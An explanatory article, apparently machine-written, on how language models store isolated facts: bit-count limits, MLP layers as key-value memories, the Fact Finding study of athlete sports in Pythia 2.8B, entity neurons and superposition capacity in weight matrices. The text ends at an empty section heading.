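# How neural networks memorise isolated facts: lookup tables, storage capacity and geometric memory

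## What an atomic fact is and where a network could keep it

Factual recall is a neural network's ability to answer a prompt with information from its training text, such as the capital of a country, the author of a book or the year a bridge opened. The best-known networks with this ability are large language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Unless such a model is connected to a search engine, the facts it recalls must come from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. Engineers don't assign facts to particular parameters, so researchers have to find out after training where the facts are stored and in what form.

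A network can produce some answers without storing each one. After training on enough English nouns, for example, it can form the plural of one that wasn't in its training data. But a stranger's date of birth can't be worked out from facts about other people, so a network that gives the right date for many strangers must have stored those dates somehow.

### Triples and atomic facts

Researchers usually represent knowledge as triples of a subject, a relation and a value. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a fact as a map from a subject and a relation to an answer, so (George Washington, birth year) maps to 1732. The format suits relations with exactly one value per subject. Nichani and colleagues exclude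 relations with many values, such as "city in France".

A fact is atomic when it doesn't follow from the other facts the network has seen. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) contrasts atomic facts with inferred ones and likens them to the axioms and theorems of a formal system. Suppose a training text includes the facts that Ada's mother is Bea and Bea's mother is Cleo. Neither fact follows from the other, so both are atomic. Together they imply that Cleo is Ada's grandmother, an inference that takes two steps, or hops, from Ada to Bea and from Bea to Cleo.

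Whether a fact is atomic therefore depends on which other facts the text gives. If the text had given only the grandmother relation and never mentioned Bea, (Ada, grandmother, Cleo) would itself be atomic.

### Counting facts in bits

The storage a fact needs is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among n equally likely options carries log2(n) bits, so a choice among eight carries three bits and a choice among 1,024 carries ten. When choices are independent, their numbers of options multiply, so their bits add.

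This is hard to apply to real facts, since nobody can list every option for, say, a person's profession and attach a probability to each. Much of the research therefore uses invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li draw each person's attributes at random from fixed lists and turn them into short English biographies, with sentences like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". A birth date combines one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.

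| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| All of a person's independent attributes | | 47.6 |

The biographies also state each person's work city in a separate sentence, but this adds almost nothing to the total because the location of the employer's headquarters determines it. Everyone who works at Meta, for example, works in Menlo Park. A network that has stored a person's employer needs only a list of 263 employers and their cities, which takes about 2,000 bits and is the same size for ten thousand people as for ten million. The work city is a compressible fact because one short rule can replace the millions of sentences that state it.

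Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, changed this detail in their own version of the biographies. They wanted a data set in which "no fact can be derived from others", so they drew each person's current city independently from a list of 800. The sentence about the city looks much the same in both data sets, but in theirs it takes another 9.6 bits per person to store.

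*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to real facts. Li calls a fact incompressible when it cannot be derived, computed or inferred from other known facts or from regularities of language. One example is the year (2014) in which students at a Chinese university first held a hacking contest called Hackergame. Li removes questions from the test if a rule generates the answer, as with the systematic name of a chemical element.

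In practice, an atomic fact can be partly compressible, because base rates narrow down its value even when nothing the network has seen determines it. Someone who has never heard of an institution can still guess that it was founded between 1500 and 2025, which Li estimates leaves around 500 possibilities, or about 9 bits. Uneven odds reduce the number of bits further. If nine in ten people in a population had the same answer to a yes-or-no question, storing each person's answer would take about 0.47 bits on average instead of one. The invented biographies avoid this complication because every option is equally likely.

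The bit count is the minimum capacity of any store that never errs. If a store has fewer distinct states than there are possible populations, two different populations must leave it in the same state, and it will return a wrong value for someone in at least one of them. The attributes of a million invented people come to 47.6 million bits, or roughly 6 megabytes, so a neural network needs at least that much capacity to store them all without error.

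### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the work on this subject concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in full. A few of them matter for facts, and a prompt such as "George Washington was born in the year" passes through them in the following order.

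The system first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of d numbers (a vector) that training adjusts like any other parameters. The length d is often a thousand or more. An embedding can be pictured as a point in a space of d dimensions, where two tokens may lie close together or far apart. The usual measure of how well two vectors match is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and near zero when they are unrelated. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all pairs of randomly chosen vectors have a dot product near zero.

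The network keeps one running vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their vectors, in those proportions, to the running vector. The position of "Washington" can therefore receive information from "George", and the last position, where the network must produce the answer, can receive information from both the name and the word "born".

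The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer") processes each position separately, through a row of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, k, and a vector of output weights, v. It takes the dot product of k with the running vector x, passes the result through a fixed function g, which in the simplest version replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies v by what comes out. The layer's output is the sum over all neurons:

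MLP(x) = g(x · k₁) v₁ + g(x · k₂) v₂ + … + g(x · kₘ) vₘ

After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the running vector at the final position with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the output scores, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. If the network recalls the fact correctly, 1732 has the highest score.

Three kinds of weights produce that score: embeddings, attention weights and MLP weights. (The output vectors are a second set of embeddings, and some models use one set for both purposes.) The MLP layers are the largest of the three in a typical model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives them 8d² parameters per layer against 4d² for attention, or two-thirds of the total. The 16-layer model it examines has d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in each layer, or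 65,536 in all. Embeddings also differ from the other weights in when they are used, which matters more than size. The embedding of "Washington" is used only when that token occurs in the text, while the MLP weights are used at every position, so any facts they hold have to share them.

Real names usually span several tokens, so no single embedding belongs to the person. Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier findings on how a network recalls a fact in that case. The first attention layer combines the name's tokens at the position of the last one. The MLP layers that follow add information about the person to this combined vector. A late attention layer then carries the part relevant to the question to the position where the answer is due. Theoretical papers mostly simplify this by giving every subject a single token.

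### Memorising, generalising and looking up

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team that tries to reverse-engineer language models, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) distinguish memorising from generalising by whether seen examples help with new ones. In a task of pure memorisation, the examples a network has seen don't help it with an unseen one, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. A task allows generalisation when the seen examples follow a rule that also works for unseen ones. Many tasks fall in between. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a learner still has to memorise "children".

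Memorising a fact also differs from memorising a sentence. A network might reproduce "Paris is the capital of France" word for word but fail when the question is rephrased. Zucchet and colleagues test for this by writing 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and holding back five of them for each person. The network must then supply the value in wording it has not seen used for that person. The facts discussed here are those stored independently of any one phrasing.

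The obvious way to store facts that follow no rule is a lookup table, a term with a strict and a loose use. Strictly, a lookup table is a list of keys with a recorded answer for each, like a telephone directory. It grows by one entry with each fact, has no answer for a key it lacks, and can be corrected one entry at a time without changing the others. Some recent language models contain tables of this literal sort. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) argues that transformers "lack a native primitive for knowledge lookup" and have to imitate one by computation, so it adds a lookup module called Engram. Engram uses only the last few tokens of the text to choose which rows of a stored table to fetch, and a separate gate sets how much of the result enters the running vector. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such layers in blocks 2 and 15.

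An ordinary transformer has no such component apart from its embeddings, where the token picks out a row. When researchers call the rest of it a lookup table, they mean that it behaves like one. That claim can be empty, because for any finite list of prompts one could write down the network's responses and get a table that matches it exactly. The Google DeepMind team points out that this works just as well for a network that generalises. To have content, the claim must be about how the weights hold the answers, specifically whether each fact has its own entry in them and whether the network gains anything from storing the facts together.

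### Two positions

The bit count limits every network, however it stores its facts, so it cannot show which method a network uses. Most researchers in the field have held that the weights store atomic facts entry by entry. The best-known version of this view comes from Geva and colleagues, who described MLP layers as key-value memories, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and its output weights are a value that favours certain next tokens. Nichani and colleagues work out the mathematics for the case in which embeddings are random and carry no information about the facts, so the attention or MLP weights must hold every association. This kind of store is called an associative memory. The Google DeepMind team goes furthest, and holds that a purely memorised set of facts has no internal structure to discover beyond the table itself. On this view,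 the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li put the capacity at 2 bits per parameter, and Li uses a figure of about that size to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that a network which learns its embeddings tends to form a geometric memory even when the facts are arbitrary. The positions of the embeddings then reflect how entities are related, including entities that never appeared together in training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a different structure, in which a subject's embedding blends the vectors for all its attributes and the MLP layer picks out the attribute needed to answer the prompt, instead of storing facts. Alberto Bietti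 is an author of both this paper and the work with Nichani on random embeddings. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, agree that embeddings can come to mirror the relations among entities, but argue that this happens only when the task and the pattern of relations leave the network few other ways to store the facts.

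## The argument that isolated facts can only be looked up

The Google DeepMind team made the fullest case for the lookup view in *Fact Finding*, published in December 2023. They tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, and largely failed. They then argued that there may be no further mechanism to find for facts of this kind.

### Keys, values and enriched subjects

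Geva and colleagues described neurons as key-value pairs, which gave a simple picture of what a stored fact could look like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the text mentions the bridge, and one feature in the layer's output stands for "in San Francisco". (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activity.) A single large weight between the two then stores the fact, because the layer adds "in San Francisco" to the running vector whenever the neuron is active.

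When a name spans several tokens, the network must combine them before this step. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised MLP layer that combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, then uses that feature to retrieve "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". The feature for the person can be a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the weights can link one pattern to another just as they link individual neurons.

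*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) reviews work by several groups that traced the route from the name to the answer. Meng and colleagues found that early MLP layers enrich the subject's vector with all the stored facts about it at once, before the model reaches the words that specify which fact is needed. Geva and colleagues described how the model later extracts the matching attribute. Hernandez and colleagues showed that a linear map, which amounts to a set of dot products, can recover many attributes from the enriched vector.

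### A search inside Pythia 2.8B

These studies showed where the lookup happens but not how the neurons carry it out. To find out, the Google DeepMind team studied one narrow kind of fact, the sports that athletes play, in one model, Pythia 2.8B. This open language model has 2.8 billion parameters and was the smallest that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes.

Each prompt gave one solved example, Tiger Woods and golf, and then asked for another athlete's sport. The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example did not favour any of them. Google DeepMind took a larger list of athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among the three sports would be right about a third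 of the time.

The researchers then simplified the model in steps, checking after each one how often it still gave the right sport. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate weights, and one head in layer 16 did most of the extraction. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the output vectors for the three sports, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. It also dropped little when the model saw only an athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport even without a question.

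The team next removed attention from layer 2 onwards by replacing its output with the average over many inputs. Accuracy was then 94% using the MLP layers up to layer 15, and 85% using those up to layer 6. For athletes whose names have two tokens, the team could also replace the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining five MLP layers, 2 to 6, had about 50,000 neurons. They turned this sum into three scores and picked the right sport 86% of the time.

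This is an unusually clean result. The five layers came from a working language model rather than a toy model, and the team had reduced the problem to how those layers turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport.

### Two hypotheses and what counted against them

The sum creates a difficulty. If f is any linear function of the two name vectors, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

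A linear network that gives both real players a high basketball score must therefore give a high score to at least one of the two swapped names. To recall only real people, the layers have to compute an AND of the first name and the surname. One neuron can do this if its input weights contribute 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", and it subtracts 1 from the total. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 when only one name matches.

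Google DeepMind's simplest hypothesis, which it called single-step detokenisation, was that many neurons work in parallel. Each would combine the raw name tokens by itself and write out everything the model has stored about the athlete. The team tested this in three experiments.

If the neurons worked in parallel, cutting the connections between the five layers should do little harm. The researchers replaced what each layer passed to each later layer with its average, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections leading from layer 2.

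If the same neurons supplied every fact about a person, disabling one of them should affect all of those facts similarly. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan, disabled one neuron at a time and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another. The only two facts with even a moderate correlation were the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year of an Olympic appearance (1992).

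The third experiment measured how much of the AND each neuron computes. The measure was a neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, minus its averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, plus its average for people with neither name. This is 1 for a perfect AND and 0 for a neuron that only adds up its inputs. For the median neuron that feeds the extracting head directly, only about 23% of this quantity arose in the neuron's own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining.

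Each experiment has a weakness. For example, layer 2 might apply a fixed change to every name that later layers undo, in which case a cut would do damage even if no real computation passed between the layers. The third result depends on many choices about which neurons to count and how, and the team was wary of relying on it. But the three experiments have different weaknesses, and all of them give evidence against single-step detokenisation.

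The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, was that the first few of the five layers scramble each name into a vector nearly unrelated to that of any other name, even one with the same surname, and the later layers map these vectors to sports. The scrambling resembles a hash function, which turns any input into an output that looks random. This would solve the problem of the swapped names, because the vector for Michael Duncan would not be built from pieces of the vectors for the two real players.

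If the early layers only scrambled names, a classifier trained on them should predict sport no better than chance, and accuracy should jump in later layers. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though with a marked step between layers 4 and 5. Scrambling should also affect famous and unknown names equally, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for names the model knew. The layers did break the equation above, as scrambling predicts, with outputs going 60 to 70% of the way to removing the linear pattern entirely. The team concluded that the strict version was false, but that a looser version, with some knowledge of sport mixed into the early scrambling, might be partly true. They could not find a way to rule it out.

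The search did find one neuron with an apparent meaning, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responds to baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. When the team replaced the neuron's output with its average, the model's loss (how far its predictions are off) on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of the neuron's role is to amplify baseball information from earlier layers. On Wikipedia text, it was also active on the word "External" in "External Links".

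### From features to tables

The team spent six to seven months of full-time work on the project without explaining the five layers. To explain why, it first distinguishes two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes an input so specifically that it is little use for anything else. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", describes something general that many inputs share. The team compares microfeatures to a list of the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, and macrofeatures to the gas's pressure and temperature.

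Two sets of coloured points show why the difference matters. In one set, the points form nine clusters arranged like a checkerboard, and each cluster has a single colour. "Lies in cluster 5" is a macrofeature that predicts the colour of any new point in that cluster. In the other set, each point has a random colour, so nothing about a point helps to predict its colour except which point it is.

Pure memorisation is the random case, where by definition seen examples give no help with unseen ones beyond base rates. A pure memorisation task therefore has no relevant macrofeatures, because a learner could note which answers tend to go with such a feature and use that to predict the answers to new examples. Whatever a network computes between question and answer must then be either an irrelevant macrofeature, which plays no part in determining the answer, or a combination of microfeatures that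 corresponds to nothing in particular.

Those combinations can always be written out over a fixed list of athletes. For example, a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is the sum 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", plus a similar term for each other athlete. Each neuron is a small lookup table, and the network's output is the sum of these tables. An invented example with three neurons shows how the sum can be right when no single table is. Each number is one neuron's contribution to a score, and a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball.

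| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | −2 | −4 | −5 | baseball |
| George Brett | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | baseball |

Every neuron here gives at least one baseball player a higher number than one of the basketball players, yet all four totals are right. Neuron 2 gives Tim Duncan a 4 only because that helps make the totals right. On this view, training finds numbers that satisfy many constraints like this, and the individual numbers have no other explanation.

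Researchers who reverse-engineer networks usually look for a circuit, a graph of simple operations in which each intermediate result means something. An image classifier, for example, may detect edges and then combine them into shapes. If the intermediate results in a memorising network are arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, no such graph exists except the trivial one that lists every input with its answer. This did not surprise the team, which held that only a lookup table can solve a pure memorisation task.

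### How much of the argument is definition

Much of this argument is true by definition. A pure memorisation task is defined as one with no relevant macrofeatures, and a table can match any function over a finite list. Neither step depends on facts about neural networks. The only empirical claim is that a network will not form meaningful intermediate states when the task doesn't reward them, because it has no need to.

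One way that claim could fail is that the definition covers only features available before the lookup. The team sets aside features such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6'8''" because they depend on the answer. But a language model stores many facts about the same person and can retrieve them in many layers. A fact retrieved in layer 2 is available to layer 5, which could use it to help retrieve another. The definition cannot settle whether networks do this.

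The argument has another weak point: even if a network has no need to arrange entities in an orderly way, it doesn't follow that it won't. Training could produce such an arrangement for reasons unrelated to any single answer, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues later argued that it does.

Even if the intermediate states mean nothing, the table could still be organised in a way someone could describe. The team suggests that each neuron might be a weak classifier, right slightly more often than chance and with errors unrelated to the others' errors, so that the sum of thousands is reliable. (Statisticians call this bagging.) The baseball neuron is a much better classifier than that, but the rest of the stack might fit this description. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build fact-storing MLP layers from a formula, with no training, so they know exactly how the weights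 store the facts. A pure table can therefore be fully explained even though no step inside it stands for a concept.

There is little direct evidence for the empirical claim. A choice among three sports carries at most 1.6 bits, so storing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes no more than about 2,400 bits. The five layers that stored them have roughly 250 million parameters, since each layer has 10,000 neurons, each with 2,560 input and 2,560 output weights. Those parameters also store a great deal besides sports, and with so few facts, many different accounts of how they store the athletes' sports would fit the data equally well. The team acknowledged that the problem was under-determined.

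The team ran a purer test on toy models, training networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels, a task with no macrofeatures. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, and had neither a few dominant neurons nor meaningful intermediate states. This supports the claim in the setting where it should be most likely to hold. But the team reported these experiments only in summary, because all the results were negative, and failing to find structure is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

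### Rules of thumb and mnemonics

Athletes' sports are not purely isolated facts, and the team did not claim they were. A classifier that sees only the embedding of an athlete's last name token does better than one that guesses from base rates. A rare surname may belong to a single famous player, and names reflect cultural origin, which is correlated with sport. The team judged that using such hints alone could not come close to the model's accuracy, and treated memorisation as the main part of the task.

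Other facts in the training text can also reveal an athlete's sport. Anyone who plays for the Los Angeles Lakers plays basketball, so a model that has stored an athlete's team and each team's sport can infer the athlete's sport. For many athletes, the sport is therefore atomic only relative to the name, and not relative to everything the model has stored.

The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and describes two forms. In the first, a rule has exceptions, as with English plurals. In the second, two facts about the same item are each arbitrary but correlated. Suppose each point is red or blue and also a cross or a circle. If colour and shape are random and unrelated, storing them takes two bits per point. If nine in ten blue points are circles and nine in ten red points are crosses, storing the colour takes one bit and storing whether the shape breaks the pattern takes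 about 0.47, or 1.47 bits in all. A network that stores the two facts together can save about a quarter of the space.

This weakens the argument against circuits. Where a rule of thumb exists, there is also a macrofeature, and it makes sense to look for it in the network's intermediate states. Only the exceptions to the rule are pure lookup. Almost everything about a famous person is correlated with something else, so most of what a language model knows about well-known people probably falls into this middle category of facts that rules of thumb partly predict.

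One reader of the posts suggested that networks might also create rules of thumb where the data contain none, as people do with mnemonics. The reader's example was base64, a scheme for writing any data as ordinary characters, in which the letter T becomes "VA==". A person memorising this might notice that V, A and T spell VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax, and remember the tax instead of the bare pair. A network might likewise express a new arbitrary fact through facts it has already stored, by amplifying a coincidence between them. Nobody offered evidence for this, but it bears on the argument because, if true, facts with no pattern among them could still be stored in a way that makes them depend on one another.

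### Several mechanisms that add up

Recall is also more complicated than a single lookup followed by a single extraction. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in the same model, Pythia 2.8B. They measured how much each attention head and the MLP layers add to the score of each possible answer, and split each head's contribution by the words it reads from.

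Some attention heads read mainly from the subject and extract facts about it whatever the question. For example, a head specialised in sports still adds to the score of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read mainly from the words that state the relation. In this example, they raise the scores of many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the final position mostly raise the scores of all plausible answers, not the right one in particular.

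Only the right answer gets support from both sides, so it scores highest. Suppose the subject side adds 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation side adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". Then Italy ends with 5, Rome with 3 and Spain with 2, although neither side alone would have picked out Italy.

Part of factual recall therefore generalises. A relation head promotes the same list of countries for every subject, so one copy of the list serves all facts about location. The network must still store a separate link for each subject, such as the one between the Colosseum and Italy, and that link is already in the enriched vector when the heads read it. The additive account is compatible with a lookup table for these links. However, judging by correct answers overestimates how much a network has looked up, since the relation alone can cut the options from the whole vocabulary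 to a few dozen countries.

Chughtai and colleagues also think of the links as one-way tables, and they connect this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. On their account, training on "A is B" strengthens the path that enriches A and extracts B. It does not strengthen the path from B to A, which uses different weights, partly because the vectors for reading a token in and writing it out are separate. A separate entry for each direction is what one would expect on the lookup view. However, they describe their evidence as indirect, and the work covers only a small, hand-written set of facts that the model already answers well.

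### Neurons that carry facts, and whether anyone can read them

If the team was right, individual neurons in the lookup layers should look like arbitrary columns of numbers. Work from 2026 is divided on this. Dai and colleagues introduced the term *knowledge neurons* in 2022 for neurons that seemed to hold particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that in GPT-2, an older model, these neurons helped route the computation and did not store facts. All 27 neurons that the study could identify individually served control purposes of this kind, while knowledge was spread across about 3,040 others in a form that is hard to interpret one neuron at a time.

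Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found something closer to a directory of entities. They looked for neurons that respond steadily to one entity across many prompts about it, such as "the origin of Donald Trump" and "the role of Donald Trump". They picked the best candidate neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, and 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

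To test whether the neurons affect recall, Yona and colleagues reversed the sign of a neuron's activation and amplified it. For the Obama neuron, this cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to about 12% of its normal level and barely affected its recall of facts about Trump. Of the 200 candidates, 131 showed a similarly selective effect. They then replaced the name in a question with the letter X, set the running vector there to an average over entities, and switched on the neuron for the missing entity. Among questions the model could answer when it saw the name, the correct answer was among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

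A neuron for one person is a microfeature with its own unit. The Google DeepMind team had considered using one neuron per entity as a readable way to build the table, but thought it too wasteful for a network to use. For famous entities in one model, training seems to have produced roughly this arrangement. The neurons aren't always exclusive, though. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The tests also somewhat overstate the result, because reversing a neuron does more than switch it off, and the researchers picked the strength of the injected signal separately for each entity. In the other six models they tried, the evidence that these neurons cause recall was weaker. The neuron also only gives access to the facts, which are stored elsewhere, in weights that the study did not decode.

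Researchers also disagree about whether neurons in general can be understood individually. Because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, many had stopped interpreting neurons one at a time and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe the activity about as sparsely as those features do, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. Cammarata argued in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons are understandable. The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported measurements from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's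 loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted whether they would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and qualified it. Larger models can do without a larger share of their neurons, but the number they need for each token still goes up. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. For someone who wants to trace one fact by hand, the number matters more than the share.

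Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, re-examined the *Fact Finding* result and confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are distributed but still readable. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

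This is the most direct challenge to the team's pessimism, but how strongly it applies depends on the kind of fact. A neuron that adds "John" represents the answer, and *Fact Finding* explicitly allowed for features of the answer after the lookup. The open question was how a network gets from the name to the answer. Related concepts could help with that step if the fact has any. A Gospel writer, for example, has links to the Bible, to other apostles and to a large body of text about all of them. The birth date of a person in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies has no such links. A neuron could represent the person or the date, but the data contain no concept in between for it to represent.

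## How a weight matrix works as a lookup table

The birth dates in the invented biographies are the clearest case for a lookup table. A weight matrix can store thousands of the table's entries on top of one another, instead of in separate rows, and still return the right one. Simple mathematics is enough to work out how many facts fit and what goes wrong when there are too many.

### Writing and reading the matrix

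Suppose each fact pairs a key with a value. The key is a vector that represents the subject, and the value is the output vector of the answer. To store one fact, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key and arrange the products in a grid, so that row a, column b holds the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. This grid is the outer product of the two vectors, written v kᵀ. To store N facts, add up their grids:

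W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To look up a fact, the network multiplies W by the key k, which gives a new vector, and takes the dot product of that vector with the output vector u of each candidate answer:

score(u) = uᵀ W k

The candidate with the highest score is the answer. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 work. Many papers call the construction Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because a weight grows when the numbers at both its ends are large at the same time.

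Storing a fact with key (1, 0) and value (0.6, 0.8) in a 2 × 2 matrix W puts 0.6 and 0.8 in the first column and zeros in the second. Storing another fact, with key (0, 1) and value (0.8, −0.6), fills the second column. Multiplying W by either key returns the matching column exactly, so W is literally a table with one column per fact. The table is now full, because a matrix with d columns can hold only d facts this way, as Nichani and colleagues point out.

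A third fact needs a key that points between the first two, and its outer product changes both columns. In a matrix with many such keys, every weight contains a piece of every fact. Researchers call this superposition.

### Interference from the other facts

If the network asks about fact x, the score of a candidate u splits into one term for each stored fact:

score(u) = (u · v₁)(k₁ · kₓ) + (u · v₂)(k₂ · kₓ) + … + (u · v_N)(k_N · kₓ)

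Each term is the product of two similarities, one between the candidate and a fact's stored value, and the other between that fact's key and the key being looked up. If all vectors have length 1, fact x contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the correct candidate's score, and anything the other facts contribute is interference.

Suppose the vectors have d = 100 numbers and point in random directions. Two such vectors have a dot product of about 1/√100 = 0.1, with a random sign. Each interfering term is the product of two such dot products, or about 0.01. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, so N of them add up to only about 0.01 × √N. For any d, the interference is about √N/d.

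| Facts stored | Right answer's score, on average | Typical interference (√N/d) | Highest score among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |

The lookup works only if the right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one, shown in the last column. The scores in that column also include two chance effects of about 0.1 each that don't grow with N, because a wrong candidate may resemble the right value and its key may resemble the key being looked up. With 100 facts, the right answer easily scores highest. With 1,000, at least one wrong answer usually scores higher, even though a typical wrong answer scores only about a third as much as the right one. With 10,000, as many facts as the matrix has weights, the lookup almost never returns the right answer.

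The matrix also returns an answer for a key it has never stored, and every term in that answer is interference. With 100 facts in the matrix, the best score for an unknown key is about 0.35, so a low score suggests that the key was never stored. With 1,000 facts, the best score for an unknown key rises to about 1.1, and the score no longer shows whether the key was stored.

### Why capacity grows with the number of weights

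The matrix outputs the right value plus noise, which is the sum of all the other values, each multiplied by a random number of size about 0.1. With 200 facts and d = 100, the noise is longer than the value itself (1.4 against 1). The lookup still works nearly every time because the network only has to pick the right value from a list of candidates, and noise in a random direction has only about a tenth of its length along any one of them.

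Capacity depends on what counts as recall. John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of d binary digits and has to reproduce a whole pattern from a damaged version. It can store about 0.14d patterns (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026, *Factual recall in linear associative memories*). Choosing the right value from a list is easier, because another fact interferes only to the extent that both its key and its value resemble the right ones. Each resemblance contributes a factor of 1/√d, so the total interference reaches the size of the signal only when the number of stored facts, N, is about d², the number of weights in the matrix.

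For this to hold, the answers must differ from fact to fact. If every answer is yes or no, only the difference between the two scores matters, and that difference is the dot product of the key with a single vector of d numbers. The matrix has d² weights, but in this case it can do no more than one neuron with d weights.

Thomas Cover used a counting argument in 1965 to show that a neuron with d weights can reproduce exactly half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 2d keys. When d is large, it can reproduce nearly all labellings of a somewhat shorter list and almost none of a somewhat longer one. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. A neuron can thus hold two random labels, or two bits, per weight.

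### The exact limit for a matrix

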